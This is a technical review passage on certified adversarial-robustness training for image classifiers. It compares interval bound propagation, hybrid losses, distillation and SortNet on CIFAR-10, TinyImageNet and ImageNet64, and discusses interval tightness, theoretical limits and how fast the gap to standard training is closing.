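Interval bounds are exact in the two-layer case only if, for every pair of an input and an output, all the paths through the hidden units push the output in the same direction, so that their effects don't cancel. This is easy to achieve if every weight is positive, but such networks are poor classifiers.

The weights can have mixed signs, but if they are all non-zero, then in any block of two inputs and two outputs, three of the signs determine the fourth. Suppose brightening pixel A raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", and brightening pixel B raises the score for "cat". Then brightening B must also raise the score for "dog", so the network cannot use B as evidence for a cat and against a dog. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

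Setting some weights to zero can avoid this constraint. If one hidden unit depends only on pixel A and another only on pixel B, each can have its own pattern of signs, and the intervals remain exact. But this requires more units, and each unit combines less information.

Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training increases tightness in linear networks, under some conditions on the gradients. They then measure tightness in four-layer ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so the methods were not tuned equally.

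| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Clean at 8/255 (%) | Certified at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 0.001 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, SABR's network has far looser intervals than IBP's and certifies 57.7% of images, compared with 51.3% for IBP's. At 8/255, both networks have nearly exact intervals and nearly the same certified accuracy, but SABR's clean accuracy is still six points higher, which matches the pattern in CTBench.

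IBP-R, which has loose intervals, has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison at 2/255 (62.0%) but falls behind both SABR and IBP at 8/255.

In a finer sweep over radii on a three-layer network, the constraints that come with high tightness lowered both certified and clean accuracy at radii below about 1.3/255. Above about 2.6/255, they raised certified accuracy because the gain in provability outweighed the loss in general accuracy. The usual small radius for CIFAR-10 lies between these two values, and 8/255 is about three times the upper one.

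Tightness after training depends mainly on the width of the box the method propagates, and much less on ε itself. A SABR box with λ = 0.25 at 8/255 is as wide as the full region at 2/255. A smaller λ would therefore relax the constraints at 8/255, as would a smaller α in MTL-IBP, but the looser network would be harder to verify over the full radius. This is a good explanation for why accuracy suffers at 8/255, but it doesn't predict that certified accuracy should stop at 35%. It also leaves open whether another training method could produce looser networks that are still provable.

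### Depth and width

If the constraints are too strict, a larger network might have enough capacity to satisfy them, depending on how the network grows.

Before training, extra width and extra depth both make intervals looser. For two linear layers with random weights and d hidden units, tightness is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for d = 500. Depth loosens the intervals much more than width because the factors multiply. With six such layers, tightness is at most 0.056³, which is less than 0.0002. The initialization of Shi and colleagues stops the intervals from exploding, but it cannot change their tightness because it only rescales the weights.

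Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that the intervals certified. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. In deeper networks, training had to increase tightness again, and the added constraints seem to have cancelled the benefit of the extra capacity. Widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width kept improving the fit, but by less and less.

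Width should also help because passing data through a narrow layer can enlarge the box. Images often vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, so a narrow layer can in principle compress them without loss, but a box does not compress as well. Mao and colleagues consider a linear network that compresses high-dimensional data through k units and reconstructs it perfectly. With k = 100, IBP's output box is about 64 times as wide as the input box, and even the tightest possible output box is about eight times as wide. A layer as wide as the data can avoid this growth by copying its input.

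At 8/255, however, doubling the width of CNN7 did not help much.

| Training | Width | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Standard | 47.35 | 34.17 |
| IBP | Double | 47.83 | 33.98 |
| SABR | Standard | 50.78 | 34.12 |
| SABR | Double | 51.56 | 34.95 |

Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but in their own results IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell slightly. SABR's gain of 0.8 points is not much larger than the usual variation between runs. Width may help at this radius, but doubling it is not enough to end the plateau.

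Tighter bounds have not replaced interval bounds at 8/255. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, the best CROWN-IBP networks at this radius relied almost entirely on interval bounds by the end of training, unlike the best ones at 2/255.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical limit behind the slow progress. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider a dataset of three points on a line, where −2 and 2 are labelled negative and 0 is labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust around each point for every radius below 1. They prove that no ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, allows IBP to verify robustness around all three points for every such radius.

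A simple attempt shows the difficulty. The network

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

equals 1 − |x|, so it classifies all three points correctly and is robust for every radius below 1. Around 0, with radius r, IBP lets both ReLUs reach r at once and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. The proof fails from r = 0.5 onwards.

Other networks can do better, but none can succeed all the way to 1. Suppose one did. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. IBP therefore could not exclude 0 for some interval inside the positive region, which contradicts the assumption.

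The theorem depends on regions that almost touch. By contrast, Baader and colleagues (2020) had shown that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. So for the three points, some network is provable at radius 0.99, though no single network is provable at every radius below 1.

Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. If points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α for 2/α + 5 or more of them, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.5, the proof is impossible for nine or more points, regardless of the number of hidden units.

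Mirman and colleagues seem to claim too much for CIFAR-10 when they present these results as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The regions around two images touch at 8/255 only if no pixel value differs by more than 16 brightness steps. Two such images would look almost identical, and few pairs from different classes are likely to be that close. CNN7 also has more than one hidden layer, so the stricter limit does not cover it. Certified accuracy counts images one by one, so a network can score well without being provable on all of them.

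Mirman and colleagues also report a little evidence against their own explanation. Their theorems do not hold in the same form for some other activation functions, such as the absolute value, but in preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with these functions made networks no easier to train or certify. The practical obstacle is more likely finding good weights in a reasonably sized network, which neither the impossibility theorems nor the approximation theorem addresses.

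### SortNet and the case for a different design

SortNet, a network without ordinary ReLU layers, is the strongest evidence that 35% is not a general limit. It is constrained to be 1-Lipschitz, which here means that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no class score changes by more than ε.

The design limits how fast the scores can change, so a perturbation of size ε can lower the correct class's score by at most ε and raise any other score by at most ε. An image is therefore provably robust if the correct class leads by more than 2ε, which is about 0.063 at 8/255. Checking this takes only the scores for the unaltered image, with no search through cases. The limit also prevents training from meeting the condition just by scaling up the weights.

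*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists SortNet's results next to those of the ReLU networks.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

At 8/255, SortNet certifies 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, with slightly higher clean accuracy. This lead is five times what interval-based methods have gained since 2021. A better verifier could not close the gap, because the AD-CERT network's accuracy under AutoAttack, an upper bound on its certified accuracy, is only 36.69%. SortNet's certified accuracy is within about two points of the adversarial accuracy of the adversarially trained CNN7 teachers.

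At 2/255 the order reverses. SortNet is 8.1 points below AD-CERT in certified accuracy and 11.5 points below it in clean accuracy, which puts it roughly level with plain IBP. This is plausibly because SortNet has the same limit on its slope at every radius, whereas a hybrid loss can relax its constraints when ε is small and rely more on branch and bound.

De Palma takes the results at 8/255 as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. Comparing SortNet with CNN7 cannot settle this, because they differ in their units, training and certificates. The adversarially trained teachers are also ReLU networks, and they classify about 42% of images correctly under attack. If most of those correct predictions hold for every perturbation within this radius, ReLU networks can represent a better classifier than interval training finds, and the difficulty is finding one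 that a verifier can check. De Palma suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz-constrained networks, which would test whether a robust teacher can help a student that does not depend on interval bounds.

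## From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Certified accuracy has plateaued on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but not on TinyImageNet or ImageNet64, where the usual radius is only 1/255. On TinyImageNet, it has risen from about 18% to more than 30% since 2021. On ImageNet64, it has more than doubled since 2018, but only to about 14%.

### What "ImageNet" means in these results

In papers on certified training, "ImageNet" nearly always means ImageNet64, a version reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. De Palma compares seven methods on ImageNet64, all at 1/255. He cites *A downsampled variant of ImageNet as an alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) for the dataset. An ImageNet64 image has 12,288 values, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers usually take 224 by 224 pixel images, which have 150,528 values.

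A certificate for the small image can still cover a full-size photo. If a system shrinks the photo by averaging blocks of pixels, an attacker who changes every pixel by at most ε also changes each average by at most ε, so the proof still holds. This argument fails for shrinking methods that give some pixels negative weights. The main drawback of low resolution is lost detail, which limits how accurate the classifier can be.

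Randomized smoothing results on ImageNet are not directly comparable with these figures, because they usually concern ℓ2 changes and give only probabilistic guarantees.

### Certified accuracy on TinyImageNet

The table shows how the results on TinyImageNet have developed, in percent.

| Year | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | IBP, recipe of Shi and colleagues | 25.92 | 17.87 |
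| 2022 | SABR | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| 2023 | STAPS | 28.98 | 22.16 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 37.56 | 26.09 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, CTBench | 35.97 | 27.73 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, average of six runs | 43.86 | 27.61 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75 | 30.67 |

The largest jump in clean accuracy came with MTL-IBP in 2023, mostly because of better settings rather than the new loss. When De Palma and colleagues retrained SABR for the MTL-IBP study, it reached 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was almost ten points above SABR's original result, and its certified accuracy was only 0.24 points below MTL-IBP's. In De Palma's newer experiments, the two methods are about level when trained without a teacher, at 26.46% certified accuracy for SABR and 26.37% for MTL-IBP. The SABR networks in those experiments were trained with a box only 0.4% as wide as the permitted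 perturbation region.

CTBench seems to have missed such settings. It reports 30.58% clean and 20.96% certified accuracy for SABR on TinyImageNet, which puts MTL-IBP almost seven points ahead in certified accuracy. A reader who knew only CTBench would conclude that the choice of hybrid loss matters a great deal on this dataset.

### Progress that survives retuning

Kaulen and colleagues also ran their search for good settings on TinyImageNet. For each method, the next table shows the retuned network with the higher certified accuracy among those they compare with earlier results. It lists clean accuracy first, then certified accuracy.

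| Method | Published | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Every method improved with retuning, but the hybrid losses kept their lead. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was 8.2 points in the original papers and is 8.5 points after retuning. Its lead over IBP grew from 8.2 to 9.1 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by contrast, retuning reduced MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP from 9.3 points to 3.6.

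This makes the TinyImageNet results the strongest evidence for continued progress. Training with a hybrid loss yields about 40% more certified images there than the older methods do, even when all the methods get the same tuning.

Kaulen and colleagues attribute MTL-IBP's improvement mainly to a smaller α and to larger radii during training. Their search allowed a training radius up to twice the tested one and an attack region up to three times as wide.

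The comparison has some weaknesses. Kaulen's team say they dropped loss fusion from CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, but they don't say whether they also did so on TinyImageNet. If they kept it, CROWN-IBP may be at a disadvantage there. They also checked how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy, but only on CIFAR-10, so the size of the effect on TinyImageNet is unknown.

SABR might also be better than the table suggests. For the seven SABR networks that Kaulen's team verified fully, results from the fast verifiers used in the search had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with results from the complete verifier. The search may therefore have discarded good SABR networks.

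### Teachers help more than on CIFAR-10

Distillation from an adversarially trained teacher also works well on TinyImageNet. De Palma repeated his CIFAR-10 comparison of four losses there, with the same number of runs for each.

| Loss | Clean, no teacher | Clean, with teacher | Certified, no teacher | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 41.31 | 43.86 | 26.45 | 27.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 41.20 | 43.85 | 26.37 | 27.26 |
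| SABR | 41.13 | 43.92 | 26.46 | 27.31 |
| IBP-R | 41.10 | 44.19 | 25.95 | 27.02 |

The teacher adds 2.6 to 3.1 points of clean accuracy, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified accuracy rises by about one point, and the confidence intervals do not overlap for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP. IBP-R has the highest clean accuracy in the table, although it does badly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its light interval penalty seems to be enough at a small radius.

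CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 4.1 points higher than that of the retuned MTL-IBP network, but its certified accuracy is 3.1 points lower. De Palma trained with the tested radius on this dataset, so a teacher might also improve networks trained with the larger radii that helped MTL-IBP.

### A weak reference network

In CTBench, a CNN7 with standard training classifies only 47.96% of TinyImageNet images correctly. The gap between this figure and the clean accuracy of certified training has fallen from 22.0 points for the 2021 version of IBP to 4.1 for CC-Dist. The full gap, between standard accuracy and certified accuracy, has fallen from 30.1 points for the same version of IBP to 17.3 for the retuned MTL-IBP network.

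These gaps look small partly because the standard networks used for comparison have low accuracy. The full gap on TinyImageNet is smaller than the 26.7 points that remain on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the standard network is also much less accurate on TinyImageNet. As a share of the standard network's accuracy, the certified accuracy of the best retuned MTL-IBP network is still lower on TinyImageNet (64%) than on CIFAR-10 (71%).

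Adversarial training lowers CNN7's clean accuracy only slightly on this dataset. Mao and colleagues report 46.78% when training with PGD attacks, 1.2 points below standard training. The radius is small, and standard training probably overfits because the dataset has only 500 training images per class.

De Palma trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on adversarial examples and got 50.90% clean accuracy. That is almost three points above the reference, a CNN7 with standard training, even though adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. With this residual network as the reference, the clean-accuracy gap for CC-Dist would be 7.0 points instead of 4.1, and a residual network with standard training would probably widen it further.

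The less accurate teacher produced the better student. With the same student settings, a CNN7 student reached 43.03% clean and 26.09% certified accuracy with the PreActResNet18 teacher, and 44.08% and 27.40% with a CNN7 teacher. De Palma had trained the PreActResNet18 teacher for 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, so training the PreActResNet18 teacher for longer might change the result.

Comparing certified accuracy with adversarial accuracy avoids using the weak standard network as a baseline. De Palma's CNN7 teacher classifies 34.17% of TinyImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack, and the retuned MTL-IBP network certifies 30.67%. Certified training therefore achieves about nine tenths of the robustness that adversarial training gives the same architecture. Much larger gains will probably need a different architecture or better adversarial training.

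### Certified accuracy on ImageNet64

ImageNet64 has the same resolution as TinyImageNet but five times as many classes. Results on ImageNet64 are much lower in De Palma's comparison.

| Year | Method | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 15.96 | 6.13 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP, Xu and colleagues | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 14.79 | 9.54 |
| 2023 | SABR, run by De Palma and colleagues | 20.33 | 12.39 |
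| 2023 | Exp-IBP | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| 2026 | CC-IBP, average of six runs | 26.41 | 13.56 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, average of six runs | 28.62 | 14.12 |

SortNet is well behind the hybrid losses here, as it is on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius and on TinyImageNet, where it has 25.69% clean and 18.18% certified accuracy.

Since 2023, most of the improvement has been in clean accuracy. CC-Dist beats Exp-IBP by 5.9 points in clean accuracy but only 0.8 points in certified accuracy. CC-IBP without a teacher accounts for 3.7 of the 5.9 points. De Palma gave CC-IBP's interval bounds a tenth of the weight he and his colleagues had used in 2023, and found that this raised both accuracies. He also widened CNN7's last hidden layer from 512 to 1,024 units so that it would have more features than classes, which may have helped too. Adding the teacher raised clean accuracy by the other 2.2 points and certified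 accuracy by 0.56 points.

Clean accuracy varies much more between runs here than on CIFAR-10. The 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist is ±0.94 points, compared with ±0.15 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Differences of one or two points between older single runs may therefore be partly due to chance. Certified accuracy is more stable, with an interval of ±0.19 points.

De Palma's ImageNet64 results include no network with standard training, so the closest comparison is his adversarially trained teacher. Its clean accuracy is 40.30%, 11.7 points above CC-Dist's average. The gap to standard training is probably larger, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

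The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 25.34%. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is only 56% of that, compared with about 90% for the retuned MTL-IBP network on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy could therefore still improve a lot here without a stronger adversarially trained network, unlike on TinyImageNet. The ratio may be lower because telling 1,000 classes apart takes more of CNN7's capacity, while interval bounds restrict how the network can use it.

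### What more classes do

To certify an image, a verifier must prove that every margin is positive: nine on CIFAR-10, 199 on TinyImageNet and 999 on ImageNet64. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing on each margin, independently of the others, it would certify 99% of robust images with ten classes, 82% with 200 and 37% with 1,000. Real margins are not independent, so the effect is weaker, but each additional class still adds a margin that the verifier could fail to prove.

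The number of classes also changes the training loss. If the interval bound gives every wrong class the same margin m, the cross-entropy for K classes is

$$L = \ln\big(1+(K-1)\,e^{-m}\big)$$

At m = 2, the image is provably robust for any number of classes K, but the loss rises from 0.80 with ten classes to 3.33 with 200 and 4.91 with 1,000. With many classes, the loss therefore still heavily penalizes images that a verifier could already certify.

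Interval training doesn't have to slow down as the number of classes grows, because one pass computes the bounds for all of them. De Palma's runtimes come to about 3.4 milliseconds per training image on TinyImageNet and 3.1 on ImageNet64. CROWN-IBP does slow down with more classes unless it uses loss fusion.

Complete verification is harder to protect from this growth. De Palma's verifier looks for the smallest of all the margins, and it expresses this minimum as extra ReLU units at the end of the network. For two margins a and b, the smaller one is

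$$\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

If a = 3 and b = 1, this gives 3 − 2 = 1. Combining the margins in pairs this way takes eight extra ReLUs for ten classes and 998 for 1,000 classes. Branch and bound may have to split any that are unstable.

To limit the problem, De Palma first computes interval and CROWN bounds and drops every margin that they prove positive. If this removes 990 of the 999 margins, the verifier has nine left, the same number as on CIFAR-10. The method works well when most wrong classes are clearly wrong, but helps less when an image has many plausible classes, such as similar breeds of dog.

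### What larger images do

Larger images add hidden units. The first two layers of CNN7 keep the image's resolution and have 64 filters each, so together they contain about 131,000 ReLUs for a CIFAR-10 image and 524,000 for a 64×64 image. If the same share of these units were unstable, the verifier would have four times as many to split.

Larger images are less of a problem for interval bounds than for verification. A 3 by 3 filter combines the same number of inputs regardless of image size, so image size does not change how fast intervals grow in each convolutional layer. Only the fully connected layer after the convolutional layers can have more inputs.

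The smaller radius offsets some of these difficulties. At 1/255, the intervals start half as wide as at 2/255, and hybrid losses can give them very little weight. De Palma sets α for CC-IBP to 0.003 on TinyImageNet and 0.005 on ImageNet64, compared with 0.01 and 0.5 at the two CIFAR-10 radii. The results on the larger datasets therefore confirm that hybrid training works at small radii, but they do not show whether it would stall at a larger radius, as it did on CIFAR-10.

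### Training and verification costs

De Palma ran each experiment on a single GPU. The table converts his measurements for CC-Dist into hours and days.

| Task | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.5 hours | 15 hours | 3.7 days |
| Training the teacher | 0.6 hours | 9.6 hours | 1.3 days |
| Verification (estimate) | 30 hours | 77 hours | 14 days |

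The estimate of 14 days for ImageNet64 was extrapolated from the first 500 test images. Elsewhere, De Palma gives a maximum of roughly 12 days for his verification runs. The first 500 images are not typical, since the verifier certified 5.6% of them but 13.96% of all 50,000 for the same network, so the extrapolation could easily be off by two days.

ImageNet64 takes so long to verify partly because it has five times as many test images as the other datasets, and partly because each difficult image takes longer. The verifier does not need to prove anything about images on which an attack succeeds. Dividing the total time by the number of images that withstand AutoAttack gives about 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 85 on TinyImageNet and more than 100 on ImageNet64. De Palma acknowledges that this kind of verification is too slow to check each input in a real-time system.

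Research on ImageNet64 takes a lot of compute. De Palma estimates that training and verifying six CC-Dist and six CC-IBP networks takes about six months on one GPU, even without tuning. He left SABR and MTL-IBP out of his ImageNet64 experiments because of the compute they would require.

Tuning takes a lot of compute even on TinyImageNet. The searches by Kaulen and colleagues took about 5,400 GPU-hours for the four methods, six times as long as on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Complete verification of the selected networks took another 1,700 hours. Lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 250 would have cut verification from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR, with little effect on which networks were on the fronts.

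Kaulen's team did not extend their search to ImageNet64, and no one has retuned the methods behind the 2018 and 2020 results there as thoroughly as IBP and CROWN-IBP were retuned on the smaller datasets. On TinyImageNet, retuning raised the certified accuracy of IBP and CROWN-IBP by about four points, so the rise from 6% to 14% on ImageNet64 probably overstates the progress in training methods.

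## Whether the gap to standard training is closing

At small radii, certified training has recovered much of the accuracy it used to lose. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it has recovered some clean accuracy but almost no certified accuracy. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on the radius, on which gap one measures, and on the reference network, because standard and adversarial training have improved too.

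### The record from 2018 to 2026

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Published figures are those first reported for each method, and those for CC-Dist are averages over six runs. The retuned figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, who compare two networks per method with earlier results on each benchmark. The table shows the network with the higher certified accuracy.

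| Year | Method | Figures | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | Published | 70.16 / 50.02 | 49.49 / 32.04 | – |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | Published | 71.52 / 53.97 | 45.98 / 33.06 | – |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP, version of Xu and colleagues | Published | – | 46.29 / 33.38 | 25.62 / 17.93 |
| 2020 | COLT | Published | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | – |
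| 2021 | IBP, recipe of Shi and colleagues | Published | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| 2022 | SABR | Published | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| 2022 | SortNet | Published | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| 2023 | STAPS | Published | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 28.98 / 22.16 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | Published | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 |
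| 2026 | CC-Dist | Published | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | Published | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | – |
| 2026 | IBP | Retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| 2026 | CROWN-IBP | Retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| 2026 | SABR | Retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP | Retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

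At 8/255, the four retuned methods are within one point of each other in certified accuracy, and the oldest, plain IBP from 2018, is slightly ahead. The other IBP network in the comparison by Kaulen and colleagues, which is also well tuned, has 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy. CC-Dist, the best network at this radius trained with a teacher and a hybrid loss, has the same certified accuracy on average and only 2.6 points more clean accuracy.

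### Gaps to a fixed standard network

The next table uses a fixed reference, the CNN7 that Mao and colleagues trained with standard training for CTBench, and gives the gaps to it in percentage points. This reference correctly classifies 91.27% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. For SABR, the table uses retuned networks with higher clean accuracy than those above. They reach 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 56.06% clean and 34.26% certified accuracy at 8/255.

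| Benchmark | Network | Clean-accuracy gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 19.8 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist, 2026 | 9.7 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 9.3 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 45.3 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist, 2026 | 36.1 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR, retuned | 35.2 | 57.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP, 2021 | 22.0 | 30.1 |
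| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist, 2026 | 4.1 | 20.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 8.2 | 17.3 |

At 2/255, the clean-accuracy gap has halved since 2019 and the full gap has shrunk by more than a quarter. The single CC-Dist run that De Palma compares with earlier methods has a full gap of 26.7 points. Among the interval-trained networks, AD-CERT has the smallest full gap on CIFAR-10 at both radii, with 26.2 points at 2/255 and 55.4 at 8/255. SortNet, which does not rely on interval bounds, has a smaller full gap of 50.9 points at 8/255.

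At 8/255, the clean-accuracy gap has shrunk by about nine points since CROWN-IBP, almost as much as at 2/255. Measured from the 2018 IBP network, which had higher clean accuracy than CROWN-IBP, it has shrunk by 5.7 points. The full gap has barely changed from either starting point.

New training methods account for only part of the improvement at 2/255. Retuned CROWN-IBP, checked with a modern verifier, has a full gap of 30.3 points. The 2019 method could therefore have achieved about two thirds of the fall from 37.3 to 26.8 points with better tuning, a newer network and a complete verifier. This matters for judging the rate of progress, because the gain from correcting poor tuning can't be repeated.

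All of these gaps are probably somewhat too small, since the researchers tuned most of the certified networks on the test images.

### The pace at 2/255

Certified accuracy at 2/255 rose by 8.9 points between CROWN-IBP in 2019 and SABR in October 2022, then by another 1.8 points between SABR and the first CC-Dist run, published in February 2026. Each period lasted a little over three years, so the pace fell from nearly three points a year to about half a point. Including AD-CERT, which followed in June 2026, raises the later pace only to 0.6 points a year.

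These numbers overstate the slowdown, because the first period includes the switch from incomplete to complete verifiers. When Müller and colleagues ran the same complete verifier on the SABR and CROWN-IBP networks, SABR led by 4.4 points. On that basis, the pace fell by a factor of about two and a half rather than five.

Progress in the first period was also uneven, so the record is better described as one large jump followed by slow improvement than as a steady pace that suddenly dropped. COLT alone accounted for 6.5 of the 8.9 points, within about a year of CROWN-IBP. Certified accuracy has risen by 4.6 points in the six years since COLT.

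Progress could also have slowed because there was less left to gain. De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7 correctly classifies 73.26% of images under AutoAttack at this radius, a rough ceiling for certified training with the same network. CROWN-IBP was 19.3 points below that ceiling, SABR 10.4 and CC-Dist 8.8. The remaining distance shrank by 46% in the first period, from CROWN-IBP to SABR, but by only 15% in the second, from SABR to CC-Dist. Having less left to gain therefore explains only part of the slowdown.

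On TinyImageNet, published gains in certified accuracy have grown, mostly because of better tuning. SABR certified 2.6 points more than the 2021 IBP recipe, and the retuned MTL-IBP network certifies 10.2 points more than SABR originally did. Retuning SABR alone accounts for 8.4 of those 10.2 points, making up for poor settings in 2022. With equal tuning, most of the gain came with the move to hybrid losses, and the choice among them has added much less. SABR is 6.7 points above CROWN-IBP, and MTL-IBP is only 1.8 above SABR. The corresponding differences on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are 3.5 points and 0.1.

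### A moving standard reference

Standard networks have also improved. The one that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2018 had a clean accuracy of 83.34%, almost eight points below CTBench's CNN7. Comparing each certified network with the standard network of its own time gives a considerably different estimate of how much the gap has closed.

| Full gap, in points | 2018, IBP | 2026, AD-CERT | Change |
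|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, fixed reference (91.27%) | 41.3 | 26.2 | −15.1 |
| 2/255, reference of the time | 33.3 | 26.2 | −7.1 |
| 8/255, fixed reference (91.27%) | 59.2 | 55.4 | −3.8 |
| 8/255, reference of the time | 51.3 | 55.4 | +4.1 |

With the moving reference, the full gap at 2/255 has narrowed by half as much as with a fixed one. The gap at 8/255 has widened, because certified accuracy rose by 3.8 points while standard accuracy rose by twice that.

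The best standard classifiers are more accurate than CNN7, so using them as the reference would make every gap larger. On CIFAR-10 the increase would be at most 8.7 points, because even a perfect classifier would be only that much more accurate than CNN7. AD-CERT's full gap would then be 34.9 points at 2/255 and 64.2 at 8/255. The increase could be much larger on TinyImageNet, where the reference network misclassifies more than half of the images. A better network could easily add more to the gap there than certified training has removed since 2021.

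Comparing certified and standard training on the same network design, as CTBench does, shows how much certified training itself lowers accuracy. For someone deciding whether to deploy a certified classifier, the relevant comparison is with the best network they could otherwise use. The gap in this second comparison is larger, and it grows whenever a new design improves standard training but not certified training.

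Certified training seems to have trouble exploiting new network designs. Xu and colleagues found that three more elaborate networks certified fewer CIFAR-10 images than CNN7. De Palma used CC-IBP at 2/255 to train PreActResNet18, a larger residual network. Its clean accuracy was 73.40%, about six points below that of a CNN7 trained with the same loss. Its certified accuracy was 52.88% with CROWN bounds alone, close to what a CNN7 trained with CC-IBP had reached in 2023 with an equally simple verifier. The PreActResNet18 result comes from a single run with limited tuning, and a complete verifier might have shown a clearer difference in certified accuracy between the two designs.

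### A moving adversarial reference

Some researchers compare certified training with adversarial training instead. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) describe the gap between the best results of the two approaches as wide, and write that it has severely limited the use of certified training. The size of this empirical-certified gap at 8/255 varies greatly with the choice of adversarially trained network.

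| Reference at 8/255 | Accuracy under attack (%) | Lead over AD-CERT's certified accuracy | Lead over SortNet's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7, PGD training, CTBench | 35.93 | 0.1 | −4.5 |
| CNN7, PGD training, De Palma | 41.62 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| CNN7, EDAC, CTBench | 42.48 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Best result known to Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 47.04 | 11.2 | 6.7 |

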